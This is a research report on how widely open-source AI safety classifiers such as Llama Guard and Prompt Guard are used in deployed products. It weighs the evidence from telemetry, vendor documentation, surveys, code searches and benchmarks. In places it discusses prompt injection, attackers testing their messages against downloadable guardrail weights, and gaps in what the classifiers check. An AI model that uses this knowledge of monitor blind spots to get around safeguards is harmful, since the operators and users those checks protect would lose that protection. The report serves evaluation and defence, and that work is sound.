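Services of this kind can publish how much a model is used without exposing any customer. An unofficial, undated copy of OpenRouter's *Sample code and API for Llama Guard 4 12B* shows 2.49 billion tokens a week. That would be about five million checks at 500 tokens each, or about 1.2 million at 2,000 tokens each. At the listed price of $0.18 per million tokens, this usage would bring in roughly $450 a week. If the figure is genuine, people run Llama Guard 4 through OpenRouter, but one busy product could account for all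 of the usage.

### Why complete telemetry would still not measure errors

Suppose that every guardrail reported how many messages it checked and how many it flagged. Its maker would then know the flag rate, which depends on three other quantities:

flag rate = (prevalence × recall) + ((1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The first part is the harmful messages the guardrail catches, and the second is the harmless messages it flags by mistake. Telemetry supplies the total on the left but none of the quantities on the right. Two invented products, each with a million messages, show how much remains unknown.

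| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful messages | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 40% |
| Precision | 90% | 10% |

Both products flag 2% of messages. Product A's guardrail works well, but Product B's misses most harmful messages, and nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. Someone has to read and label a sample of messages to find out which guardrail works.

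Changes in the flag rate are just as ambiguous. If it fell from 2% to 1% after an update, the new version might raise fewer false alarms, or it might miss more harmful messages. Users might also have changed what they write.

The same limit applies to a company's own monitoring. Guardrails AI's *Our approach to telemetry* explains how a company can send its validators' pass rates, fail rates and added delay to a monitoring system of its choice. NVIDIA's *Metrics for Guardrails* covers similar totals for NeMo Guardrails, which are separate from the usage data NVIDIA receives. Guardrails AI presents its metrics as a way to measure how effective the guards are. That claim is too strong, because Product A and Product B would have identical pass rates.

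Someone could label the messages afterwards, but only if the company kept them. The guardrail library described in Mend's *OpenTelemetry Integration* can record every check. If a company's records omit the checked text, a reviewer can see that the guardrail flagged a message but cannot judge whether the flag was correct.

### How much should the software collect?

The case for limiting data collection is strongest for users' messages. A guardrail may flag a user's account of self-harm or a patient's question about an overdose, and few people who write such messages expect the guardrail's maker to receive them.

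Technical data can be sensitive too. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, for its model-training library TRL, points out that, as with any web request, the receiving server can see the sender's internet address even if the message omits it. An unusual combination of hardware might also identify a company. A list of which checks each company runs would help attackers, who could download the same open weights and practise against them.

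In a public discussion of telemetry in the Go toolchain, the software used to build programs in Google's Go language, one participant doubted that collecting data unless users opt out complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Another asked what would stop people from sending false data. People could send false data to a guardrail's maker too, because anyone can read an open-source toolkit's code and imitate its messages.

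Maintainers have good reasons to want some usage data. Hugging Face uses TRL's telemetry to decide which features to invest in and which to drop, and argues that maintainers cannot otherwise know which parts of the library matter to users. Maintainers of a safety tool would also benefit from knowing how many installations still run a version with a known flaw.

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI's toolkit, 0.10.1, on PyPI, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in a public tracker of security flaws. Researchers identified it within about two hours. The maintainers then checked their telemetry and found no requests to their systems from that version. This was reassuring but not conclusive, because a machine with metrics turned off or outside connections blocked might have run it without sending a request. The maintainers still told everyone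 who had installed 0.10.1 to replace their passwords and access keys.

NVIDIA's approach is a sensible compromise for learning which features people configure. Also collecting the number of checks and flags would show whether a guardrail handles any traffic, without sending any message text. Some companies would object, though, because these counts would reveal how busy their products are.

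## Which deployed AI products are known to use an open-source guardrail?

Companies keep their telemetry and request logs private, so the best public evidence about individual products is their documentation. Five software platforms (Cloudflare, Snowflake, Databricks, SAP and Aleph Alpha) name an open-weight classifier behind one of their safety features, and in each case it is Meta's Llama Guard. The evidence for a sixth product, HubSpot's Breeze, is second-hand. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Breeze uses Purple Llama, Meta's umbrella project for safety tools, but does not specify which tools.

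The five platforms sell to other businesses. Their documents show which guardrails customers can switch on, but contain little about which ones are in use.

### Cloudflare's AI Gateway

Cloudflare publishes the most detail. Its cloud-based AI Gateway has an optional feature called Guardrails. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, last updated on August 24, 2026, names two classifiers. Llama Guard 3 8B checks for 13 kinds of harm, and Prompt Guard 2 86M looks for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Customers can choose to flag, ignore or block each category.

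Customers have to turn the feature on themselves. In Cloudflare's announcement, *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao describes a user asking OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini how to steal company data without detection. Llama Guard labels the prompt as a non-violent crime, and the gateway returns an error without sending the prompt to OpenAI. If the customer had set that category to flag instead of block, the gateway would have logged the same verdict and passed the prompt on.

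When the classifier fails to respond, the gateway blocks the request if any category is set to block, but lets it through unchecked if the customer only flags. A company that only flags could therefore wrongly believe that the classifier checks every request.

The only performance figure Cloudflare gives is a typical delay of about 500 milliseconds per request, and it gives none for accuracy. Guardrails also doesn't support streaming, the common chatbot design in which a reply appears word by word, so a company that wants streaming has to send that traffic without Guardrails.

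### Four more platforms

Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, made its Cortex Guard filter generally available on July 24, 2024 (Snowflake, 2024). Snowflake named Llama Guard 2 as the classifier in an early announcement, but its current instructions name Llama Guard 3. Programmers turn the filter on by adding an option to the request to the main model, so one feature of a product can have the filter while another lacks it. Cortex Guard checks only the model's replies, so it doesn't stop a harmful prompt from reaching the model.

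Snowflake offers a separate feature with a similar name, which *Cortex AI Guardrails* describes as protection against prompt injection for Snowflake's AI agents. A customer who reports using "Snowflake's guardrails" could mean either feature.

Databricks, another data company, uses an older classifier. Its *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* names Llama Guard 2 8B as the safety filter and the open-source tool Presidio as the detector of personal data such as card numbers. The guardrails are still in public preview, although Databricks already labels this version of its gateway "legacy".

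The filter may not cover everything, even for Databricks customers who turn it on. It is not available for agents built on Databricks or for customers' own custom models. When a model calls a function, such as a database search, the guardrails check only the final answer, not the request to the function or the intermediate results. Databricks now recommends its newer Unity AI Gateway, where customers add each guardrail themselves, according to a Databricks guide. The new gateway may not use the same classifier.

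The business software company SAP offers two content filters, Llama Guard 3 8B and Microsoft's commercial Azure Content Safety, both listed in its programming reference, *gen_ai_hub.orchestration.models package*. Filtering is optional, according to SAP's *Introduction to Orchestration*. A sample configuration in an SAP tutorial applies both filters to the same input. The share of messages blocked in that setup would reflect both filters, so judging Llama Guard alone would require separate logs.

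The German company Aleph Alpha uses Llama Guard in a service that can check both users' messages and models' answers. Each application's own policy determines which checks run. Unlike Cloudflare's feature, the service can check a streamed reply piece by piece, according to Aleph Alpha.

| Product | Open-source guardrail | Date of evidence | Default or optional | Step of adoption proved | Performance figure |
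|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Llama Guard 3 8B, Prompt Guard 2 86M | August 24, 2026 | Optional | Integrated; customers can choose to block | About 500 ms of added delay |
| Snowflake Cortex Guard | Llama Guard 3 (earlier 2) | Released July 24, 2024; current instructions undated | Optional | Integrated; blocks replies once on | None found |
| Databricks AI Gateway (legacy) | Llama Guard 2 8B, Presidio | Undated | Optional, in preview | Integrated; blocks once on | None found |
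| SAP orchestration service | Llama Guard 3 8B | Undated | Optional | Integrated | None found |
| Aleph Alpha guardrail service | Llama Guard, version not found | Undated | Set by each application's policy | Integrated | None found |
| HubSpot Breeze | Purple Llama, tool not identified | December 31, 2025 | None found | Unclear; use reported by the Index | None found |

The table has no error rates. It also can't show that Llama Guard is the most widely used guardrail, because Llama Guard's licence makes its use easier to find. Meta requires companies that build products on its Llama models to display a notice such as "Built with Llama". The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, has no such rule for companies that only run the model on their own servers, so a platform could check every message with Qwen3Guard and never mention it.

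### Products that nearly qualify

F5's *Content Guard* describes an add-on for another gateway. Administrators must enable the add-on separately, and F5 labels it "Built with Llama". It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe with a list of violated categories, exactly as Llama Guard does. F5 probably uses Llama Guard or a model derived from it, but the label would also fit one of Meta's general-purpose Llama models that F5 had trained for the task.

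IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes filters for hate speech, abuse and profanity that are on by default. The platform may well use IBM's granite-guardian-hap-125m classifier or a closely related model, since that classifier covers the same three kinds of content, but this overlap doesn't confirm it.

A listing in a model library is weaker evidence of use. Seekr's *Meta Llama-Guard model* explains that customers of its SeekrFlow platform can deploy Llama Guard 3 8B, so Seekr supplies the classifier, but this doesn't establish whether Seekr runs it in a product of its own. Other companies train their own classifiers. Salesforce, for instance, developed guard models that also rate how severe a violation is, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the company can download them.

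The table omits Groq, a company that hosts models, and LionGuard, a classifier from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, because no product document turned up for either. Either could still be in wide use.

### Why an offer is not evidence of use

A gateway's documentation doesn't show how many customers use its guardrails or how much traffic those customers account for. Suppose 200 of a gateway's 1,000 customers turn on its guardrails, and 50 of those set at least one category to block. Those 50 might be small firms with 1% of the gateway's traffic or large ones with 60%, and the documentation would be the same.

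Cloudflare's platform has reached step two of the five adoption steps for all customers, because its code contains a working call to the classifier. Each customer decides whether to go further. Cloudflare's billing records could show how many have, but its instructions don't give the number.

Defaults matter because many customers never change them. *Add guardrails to the content AI creates* (2026), a release note from the marketing platform Customer.io, announces filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. The filters are part of Google's closed Gemini service, but the arrangement is the same as on platforms that use Llama Guard. An administrator can choose a level from "Off" to the strictest blocking. The default is "Off", so a customer that never changes the setting gets no filtering from this feature.

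On platforms like IBM's, guardrails are on by default, so customers use them unless they turn them off. Documentation that a guardrail is on by default is therefore much better evidence of use than documentation that it is available. It doesn't prove that a particular customer uses the guardrail, because they may have turned it off after too many false alarms.

### HubSpot Breeze and Purple Llama

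HubSpot sells software for marketing, sales and customer service. Its Breeze agents can answer customers' questions, research sales prospects and write social media posts. HubSpot operates these agents, so it would be the company using the guardrail, and a clear statement from it would be better evidence of use than another platform's list of guardrail options.

Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze uses Purple Llama as "a model protection layer" and that the security firm PacketLabs tested the product for weaknesses. They add that HubSpot gives no methodology or results.

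Purple Llama is a collection of resources, so the name doesn't identify a specific piece of software. At launch, it consisted of a 27-page guide to responsible use, the Llama Guard classifier and a set of cybersecurity tests, according to Willison's (2023) blog post *8th December 2023*. Meta has since added more tools, including Prompt Guard. A "protection layer" suggests a classifier that runs on live messages, and Llama Guard is the obvious candidate. But Staufer and colleagues also write that Breeze constrains its agents through tool permissions and user roles "rather than content-level guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with a content classifier checking every message.

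HubSpot's own descriptions don't show whether it runs Llama Guard. *Breeze Agents* lists three security frameworks for each agent, including the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. These frameworks are guidance for people who build or assess AI systems, and a company can follow all three without running Llama Guard. HubSpot's model cards page mentions content moderation models, both its own and other companies', but doesn't name them.

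Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a security company's rating, also describes Purple Llama filtering both inputs and outputs, and counts this in Breeze's favor. But it cites the AI Agent Index for Purple Llama, so the two sources are not independent. The rating is also inconsistent, giving Breeze's overall score as 4.01 in one place and 2.93 in another. Breeze therefore belongs in the table as a reported case, since only HubSpot can confirm which tool it runs and on which messages.

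### What the AI Agent Index found

The Index is the most systematic attempt to record what companies disclose about the safety of deployed AI products. It covers agents, which are AI systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, general-purpose, usable without programming, and prominent. They judged prominence by searches, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or the developer's size or standing. The 30 are 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

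The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, such as its price, the models it uses and its safety measures, for a total of 1,350 entries current to December 31, 2025. Seven of the researchers worked from public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and a second person reviewed every entry. They ran no experiments, so a documented guardrail counts whether or not it works.

The Index lists no documented guardrails for 9 of the 30 agents. Eight of its 45 fields cover safety, evaluation and impact, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields (56%) had no public information, compared with 17% of entries across the whole Index. Business platforms had the highest share of missing safety entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight fields. Moonshot AI's and Manus's agents each had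 information in only one.

The Index labels a feature "none found" when its researchers found no public information about it, and "none" when they confirmed that it is absent. Tansley, the invented retailer whose classifier has been off for two years, would get "none found" if it published nothing about the classifier. It would get the same label if the classifier were blocking harmful messages every day. Customer.io's release note would support a "none" for filtering under the default settings, because the company states that no filtering applies.

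The same interpretation applies to the result for the nine agents. If all nine are "none found", between 21 and 30 of the agents have a guardrail of some kind. Reporting that 30% of leading agents lack guardrails would treat missing documentation as proof that no guardrail exists.

Not all of the 21 agents with documented guardrails have a safety classifier, because the Index also counts limits on which tools an agent may use, lists of blocked websites and requests for the user's approval as guardrails. Claude Code's entry lists all of these along with classifiers that scan content for hidden instructions. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that customers can choose to set up. The Index has no separate field for a classifier's name or whether its weights are open, so it can't be used to count the products that use open-source guardrails.

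Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entries on December 12, 2025 and allowed about four weeks for corrections. By publication, 23% had responded in some form, but only 4 of 30 had made substantive comments. The other entries rely on what the researchers could find themselves. They searched in English and Mandarin and acknowledge that they may have missed documents in other languages and internal safety work.

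The sample also leaves out specialised products, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, and tools that only a company's own staff can use. Small open-weight classifiers may be more common in these products, since the companies that build them often have no safety team to train a classifier of their own. Or they may be less common, if those companies rely entirely on the main model's safety training. We can't tell which from the Index.

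### Osprey's named users

ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* names the social network Bluesky, the chat service Discord and the open messaging system Matrix as users of Osprey, the organization's open-source tool for detecting abuse on online platforms.

Osprey is a rules engine that applies conditions written by a platform's staff. For example, a rule might suspend any account that is less than an hour old and has sent the same link to 50 people. This rule doesn't require a model to judge whether the messages are harmful. Other rules could use a classifier's score as a condition, but Discord's use of Osprey doesn't show whether it has any such rules or which classifier supplies the scores. ROOST lists its collection of safety models as a separate project.

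Osprey also has a different main purpose from an AI guardrail. It looks for abuse among a platform's users, who may never talk to a language model. For both reasons, counting its three named users as adopters of AI guardrails would be a mistake.

The example still shows that well-known companies will let others name the safety software they run. Osprey may be an easy case for disclosure, though, because an attacker who downloads the engine doesn't get the rules Discord has written for it, whereas downloading Llama Guard provides the weights that produce its verdicts.

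### Why companies stay silent, and what customers lose

The best argument for keeping a product's guardrail secret is that an attacker who knows it uses Llama Guard 3 can practise against the same weights. The argument is weaker for closed commercial filters, because attackers can't download them and have to make every attempt through a service that may detect it.

But keeping the guardrail's identity secret offers limited protection, because there are only a few popular guardrail families and a determined attacker can practise against all of them. Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks publish the name and version of the classifier they use, so they evidently consider the risk acceptable.

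Companies can also disclose a good deal while keeping the most sensitive details private. In an account of safety tests involving the firm Chatterbox Labs, Red Hat explains how the teams worked together and which behaviours they improved, but withholds the specific attacks "for security reasons". A product's operator could similarly name its classifier without revealing its thresholds, custom rules or known failures.

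Companies also have more ordinary reasons not to name the guardrail they use. A company that names a classifier has to update its documents whenever it changes the model, as Snowflake did when it moved from Llama Guard 2 to 3. Naming one may also invite complaints when it fails. Cloudflare addresses this by offering Llama Guard "as-is" and making customers responsible for the results. Some companies may not have named their guardrail because no customer has asked about it.

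Vague wording avoids these problems but gives customers little information. Okta's *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* (2026) describes safeguards that "may include" cleaning up inputs, blocking listed terms and checking outputs, depending on the product and feature, so a customer can't tell from the card which ones apply to the agent it is buying.

The name and version of a guardrail can matter a lot to a customer. Cloudflare lists eight languages for its Llama Guard classifier: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A retailer with Polish customers can tell from this list that it needs to test the filter in Polish before relying on it, or choose another. If Cloudflare had only promised "advanced content safety", the retailer might not have discovered the problem until a customer complained. A Databricks customer likewise needs to know that the guardrails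 skip function calls, which reading about Llama Guard's accuracy would not reveal.

Staufer and colleagues considered whether their work might direct attackers to weakly protected products, but concluded that the benefits outweighed this risk, partly because they used only public information. They also suggested that structured reporting requirements may be needed because voluntary reporting falls short. On balance, there is a stronger case for disclosing the classifier's name, version, default setting and what it leaves unchecked than for hiding them, because attackers can work around a missing name fairly easily, but customers need it to look up even basic facts such as which languages the classifier supports.

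A company that is still afraid to publish these details could share them with paying customers under a confidentiality agreement. That would be enough for the Polish retailer, but outside researchers would have to record another "none found" result.

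## What do surveys and public code reveal about use?

When a company publishes nothing about its guardrails, researchers can ask its staff or search public code for signs of them. So far, neither approach has produced an estimate of how many deployed products use an open-source guardrail. Existing surveys either sample an unrepresentative group or omit questions about open-source guardrail use, and most commercial code is private.

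### The AI Alliance survey

The AI Alliance is an association of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI. Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed its members about the state of open-source trust and safety in 2024 and received 110 responses. They wanted to know which tools, evaluations and methods members apply, where the major gaps are, and what developers need most.

On average, respondents rated the importance of safety at about 8 out of 10. Their main reasons were legal, followed by regulation and customer satisfaction. Two-thirds had not seen a use case that was too risky to deploy. They most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming (software that searches for ways to make a model misbehave) and better guardrails.

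Requests for better guardrails don't show how many respondents already had one. The survey's written results on tool use name only one open-source guardrail, IBM's Granite Guardian, which is listed under "other tools used" with homegrown tools and two other products. Most of the results are in charts, and the text doesn't give the share of respondents who used any particular guardrail. It also doesn't define "use", so a mention could mean any of the five steps of adoption.

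Suppose half of the 110 respondents had reported using a particular classifier. For a random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 110) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 percentage points either way, giving a range of 41% to 59%.

The larger problem is that the respondents were not a random sample. Organisations that join an alliance for open AI probably use open tools more than others do, and the members who care most about safety are the most likely to fill in a survey about it. Meta, which makes Llama Guard, and IBM, which makes Granite Guardian, also lead the Alliance's trust and safety work. A hundred times as many responses from the same kinds of people would cut the margin of error to under one point but would not reduce this bias.

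About half the respondents came from enterprises, which make up only 19% of the Alliance's 140 or so members. That is roughly 55 responses from about 27 enterprises. Unless many respondents classified their employers differently from the Alliance, some companies must have had more than one person answer. The percentages therefore don't show what share of member organisations use a tool, let alone what share of products do.

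### Other surveys

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent survey of deployed systems. It is based on 306 responses from people who build AI agents and interviews with 20 teams. The main analysis uses the 86 responses from people whose systems were in production or a pilot. The questionnaire has separate answers for production and pilots, and a question on whether the team uses an openly available agent framework (a ready-made library for building agents).

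None of the survey's 47 questions is about guardrails or safety classifiers. The closest is about how teams gain confidence in the quality of their system's output. Among the 31 respondents with deployed systems who answered it, 74% relied on human review and 52% on evaluation by a model. The 52% is not an estimate of guardrail use, because judging whether an answer is correct is a different task from judging whether it is harmful.

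The interviews suggest why guardrails might be uncommon. Teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and often relied on limiting what the agent could do, for example by giving it read-only access. Just over half of the deployed systems in the survey served the company's own employees, so mistakes had milder consequences. Pan and colleagues caution against treating their findings as "fixed prevalence estimates".

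Their paper also shows how the word "guardrails" can be ambiguous. It says that very long prompts are typical of customer-facing agents that need "extensive guardrails", which here appears to mean written instructions to the main model. A team whose only protection is a paragraph telling the model to avoid medical advice could honestly answer "yes" to a survey question about guardrails.

Consultancy and vendor surveys ask about guardrails, but they are useful mainly as leads for further research. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* lists guardrails among the safeguards that organisations use with open-source AI, alongside outside evaluation of models and stronger information security. Its summary names no specific guardrail and gives no percentage for this answer. A company could also count as using a guardrail if it used a commercial filter with an open model.

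| Survey | Covers guardrails | Separates open from commercial tools | Separates pilots from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance, by Spisak and colleagues | Yes, among tools and requests | Lists some tools by name | Not in the written findings |
| Pan and colleagues | No | Only for agent frameworks | Yes |
| McKinsey | Yes, as one safeguard among several | Not for guardrails in the summary | Not in the summary |

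No survey from 2025 or 2026 by a statistical agency, foundation or standards body turned up that asks about guardrails.

### What users of open models discuss

Online forums avoid the wording problem because people describe what they do in their own terms. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run open models on their own hardware. They closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments, selected from more than 52,000 posts written between March 2023 and January 2025.

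Members wanted privacy, control and low costs. One used a local model in therapy work to protect patients' data. Another complained that unannounced updates to a commercial service had broken their workflows. A third calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosting firm.

Safety classifiers don't appear in the study's tables of themes or in its list of projects that members shared. When members discussed safety filters, they mostly wanted to avoid them. The researchers coded 34 passages under censorship, and in 26 of them members argued that models shouldn't be censored. Some members chose "uncensored" versions of models for horror stories or erotic role-play, and wanted to set their own safety standards.

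This is weak evidence about companies. Someone who runs a model alone at home is its only user, so a guardrail would block nobody else, whereas a guardrail on a bank's public chatbot could block customers. Lee and colleagues may also have missed relevant threads, because they chose 23 of 56 topics and then looked at the posts with the most comments. Few members state their profession, so the study can't separate hobbyists from engineers who deploy models at work. The study does show that people can be enthusiastic about open models without being interested in open guardrails.

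### Searching public code

A guardrail leaves recognisable text in a program's code. On GitHub, a researcher can search for:

- a package name, such as `nemoguardrails` or `guardrails-ai`, in the file that lists what a program needs to install;
- an import line, which loads the toolkit into the program;
- a model name, such as `meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B`, in the code or a settings file.

A package name shows only that the program installs the toolkit. If the code also sends messages to the guardrail, the project has reached step two, integration. To learn more, the researcher has to trace the verdict through the code to see whether "unsafe" stops the message or only adds a line to a log, and check whether the guardrail is on by default. Public code still doesn't show what happens in a live product, because the operator may override the default in a private settings file.

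Code searches overcount use because they include tutorials, abandoned experiments and copies of the same project. They also miss companies that turn on Llama Guard in Cloudflare's gateway, because the classifier's name doesn't appear in the application's code.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source AI agents rather than relying on keyword searches alone. Each project had at least 100 GitHub stars. In 148 of them, the agent could run commands on a computer. Of these projects, 137 (93%) had some form of approval or authorisation control, and 103 (70%) could run actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do.

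The study has no separate category for content-safety classifiers, so it doesn't report how many projects use them. They may be rare in agents that are more likely to do harm by deleting a file than by writing an offensive reply. Or the reviewers may have included them in a broader category, such as "permission and policy controls". Only 8 of the 157 projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

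Dai and colleagues say that their labels record whether a mechanism is present, not its "validated runtime effectiveness". They also warn that a control on one route to an action may not cover another route. An agent might ask for approval when a person types commands but skip this step in automatic mode. A guardrail can have the same gap, which a code search would miss if it stopped at the first call to the classifier.

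Their work makes it easy to get a first estimate of guardrail use. They recorded the exact version of each project they reviewed, so someone could search the same 157 projects for the names of the main guardrails and report the share that contain them. The result would describe popular open-source agents rather than deployed products in general. The sample includes OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, two coding agents whose makers could run classifiers on their own servers without any sign of it in the public code.

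GitHub can also list public projects that depend on a given package, but no dated count turned up for NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI or any-guardrail. Such a count might miss many serious deployments. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their agents in-house instead of using an outside framework, some because company policy prohibited certain external libraries. If teams treat guardrail toolkits the same way, the toolkits will be more common in public experiments than in commercial products.

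Researchers can sometimes identify a product's guardrail by testing the product from outside. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this in experiments with four open-source guardrails.

### Demo applications on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts more than a million public applications, called Spaces, that people can try in a browser. The creator of a Space can list the models it uses in a standard field, which makes these links much easier to count than calls in code. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected all such links as of February 3, 2026, for *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*. Of 2.56 million models, only 57,414 (2.24%) had a link from at least one Space, and the most-linked tenth of those accounted for 79.8% of the links.

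The study found 667,817 links in total, or about 12 for each model that had any. Prompt Guard has 31 Spaces, which is above that average but small compared with its 4.5 million monthly downloads. Most models get few links, so a small number of Spaces doesn't mean that developers have rejected a guardrail.

A link also reveals little about what the guardrail does in the application. One Space might show visitors Prompt Guard's score for a sentence they type, another might run a chatbot that uses Prompt Guard to block attacks, and a third might compare 20 classifiers on a test set. Each adds one link, but only the chatbot uses Prompt Guard as a guardrail. Wang and colleagues suggest that models whose output is easy to demonstrate are more likely to appear in Spaces, which puts guardrails at a disadvantage because a working one is mostly invisible.

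A link between a guardrail and a Space is evidence that someone has built a public application around the guardrail, and inspecting the Space can show whether it checks visitors' messages. Wang and colleagues state that a link to a Space is not the same as commercial deployment or production adoption. Their data exclude private products, applications hosted elsewhere and models that a Space calls without listing them.

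### A survey that would answer the question

A useful survey needs a defined population of products, such as every chatbot or assistant that runs on a large language model, belongs to a company with at least 50 employees in a given country, and was available to at least some customers on March 1, 2027. Statistical agencies keep registers of companies, so they could sample companies at random and ask each one to list its eligible products.

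The researchers would then pick one product at random from each list and give more weight to answers from companies with longer lists. Pan and colleagues instead let respondents choose a system, and suggested the one they knew best or the one closest to full production. That was reasonable for studying how successful agents work, but the same method would probably exaggerate how many products have mature safeguards.

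The engineer responsible for the product would answer these questions:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| On March 1, 2027, which customers could use the product? | All intended customers; a limited pilot group; don't know |
| On that date, did any software separate from the main model check messages or replies for harmful content or attempts to override the model's instructions? Do not count instructions in the main model's prompt. | Customers' messages; the product's replies; both; neither; don't know |
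| Which model or service made these checks? Give the name and version. | Free text; built in-house; chosen by a cloud or gateway provider, name unknown; don't know |
| What happened when a check found a problem? | The software blocked or changed the message; it only recorded the problem or alerted a person; it depended on the type of problem; don't know |
| In the seven days before March 1, what share of all messages and replies did the software check? | A percentage from logs; an estimated percentage; don't know |

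The questions avoid the word "guardrail" because engineers use it for several different things. They also don't ask whether the tool is open-source, since respondents may not know and researchers can work it out from its name. "Don't know" and "neither" are separate answers because a company's gateway may run a classifier that the engineer has never heard of.

The researchers would need about 385 completed answers to estimate a share near 50% to within 5 points. If one company in five had an eligible product and 40% of those replied, they would have to contact about 4,800 companies.

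They should also check some of the answers against documents. Suppose that 40% of respondents report a separate check and 60% report none. The researchers pick 30 products from each group and ask for a live settings file, a hosting bill or a week's count from the logs. The documents confirm the check for 24 of the 30 in the "yes" group, and show an active check for 3 of the 30 in the "no" group. The corrected estimate is then

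(0.40 × 24/30) + (0.60 × 3/30) = 0.38

or 38%. The total barely changes, even though 9 of the 60 answers were wrong, because the errors partly cancel out. They might not cancel out for a single classifier, so the researchers should repeat the calculation for each one they report.

The most serious remaining problem is that many companies don't reply. With a 40% response rate, an estimate of 38% among those who answered could mean anything from 15% to 75% of all eligible products. The true share is probably below 38%, since a company without any checks has good reason to ignore the survey. Voluntary requests can get response rates even lower than 40%, as Staufer and colleagues found with the AI Agent Index. A statistical agency with the legal power to require answers could largely avoid this problem. It could also promise to publish only totals, to keep each company's choice of classifier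 private.

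## How well do the classifiers perform in tests, and do the tests predict production?

Most of the public evidence on how often guardrails are right comes from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of messages already labelled safe or unsafe. Researchers run each classifier on the same collection and count its errors. This makes classifiers easy to compare, but the messages may have little in common with what, for example, a bank's customers type.

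### Four recent comparisons

The May 2026 paper by Harsh and colleagues, all at the AI company Domyn, covers 14 open-source classifiers and 79,331 English prompts. The prompts come from four public collections, but RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the total and every safe prompt. Its labels come from Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, so for most of this test an "error" is a disagreement with another piece of software. A prompt counts as unsafe if any of seven toxicity scores is above 0.5.

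Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models are among those compared, but describes its analysis as independent. The benchmark uses 7,232 prompts from three public sets. The largest, ToxicChat, contains 5,083 real messages to a public chatbot demo, about 7% of them toxic, which makes it the closest of the three to live traffic. XSTest has only 450 prompts, including 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words. The headline score weights the three sets equally, so XSTest's 450 prompts determine a third of it. Some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, and Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guardrail is best.

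*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails, including commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The researchers came from universities and Virtue AI, an AI security company. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents in eight domains, such as finance, law and education. Language models then wrote messages that broke each rule and harmless messages on the same topics, more than 100,000 in total.

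*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by Red Hat staff in October, compares Red Hat's own guardrails with a group of models called Jev decision models. Cyril presents the comparison as a test of safety, cost and delay for companies moving AI applications into production.

Companies that sell or promote guardrails were therefore involved in at least three of the four comparisons. Their involvement is a reason to look closely at the choice of test sets and settings, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Artificial Analysis makes that scrutiny easier by publishing the instructions it gave each model.

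It measured delay with nearly all the models running on powerful NVIDIA B200-class processors and handling one request at a time. This is a fair way to compare models, but a busy product may have hundreds of requests waiting at once, often on cheaper hardware. Cloudflare's typical delay of 500 milliseconds is a better guide to the delay its customers would experience.

### The ranking depends on the measure

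Many benchmarks rank classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table gives results for seven of the 14 classifiers that Harsh and colleagues compared. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's figures for recall, precision and the share of prompts that are unsafe.

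| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 84% | 46% | 69% | 76% |
| Nemotron Safety, 8B | 77% | 31% | 75% | 76% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 74% | 33% | 73% | 73% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 69% | 25% | 77% | 73% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 45% | 12% | 82% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 33% | 11% | 79% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 25% | 7% | 81% | 38% |

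A chart in the same paper implies higher false positive rates for several models, including 27% for Llama Guard and 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but in both sets of figures the classifiers that catch the largest share of harmful prompts also flag the largest share of harmless ones.

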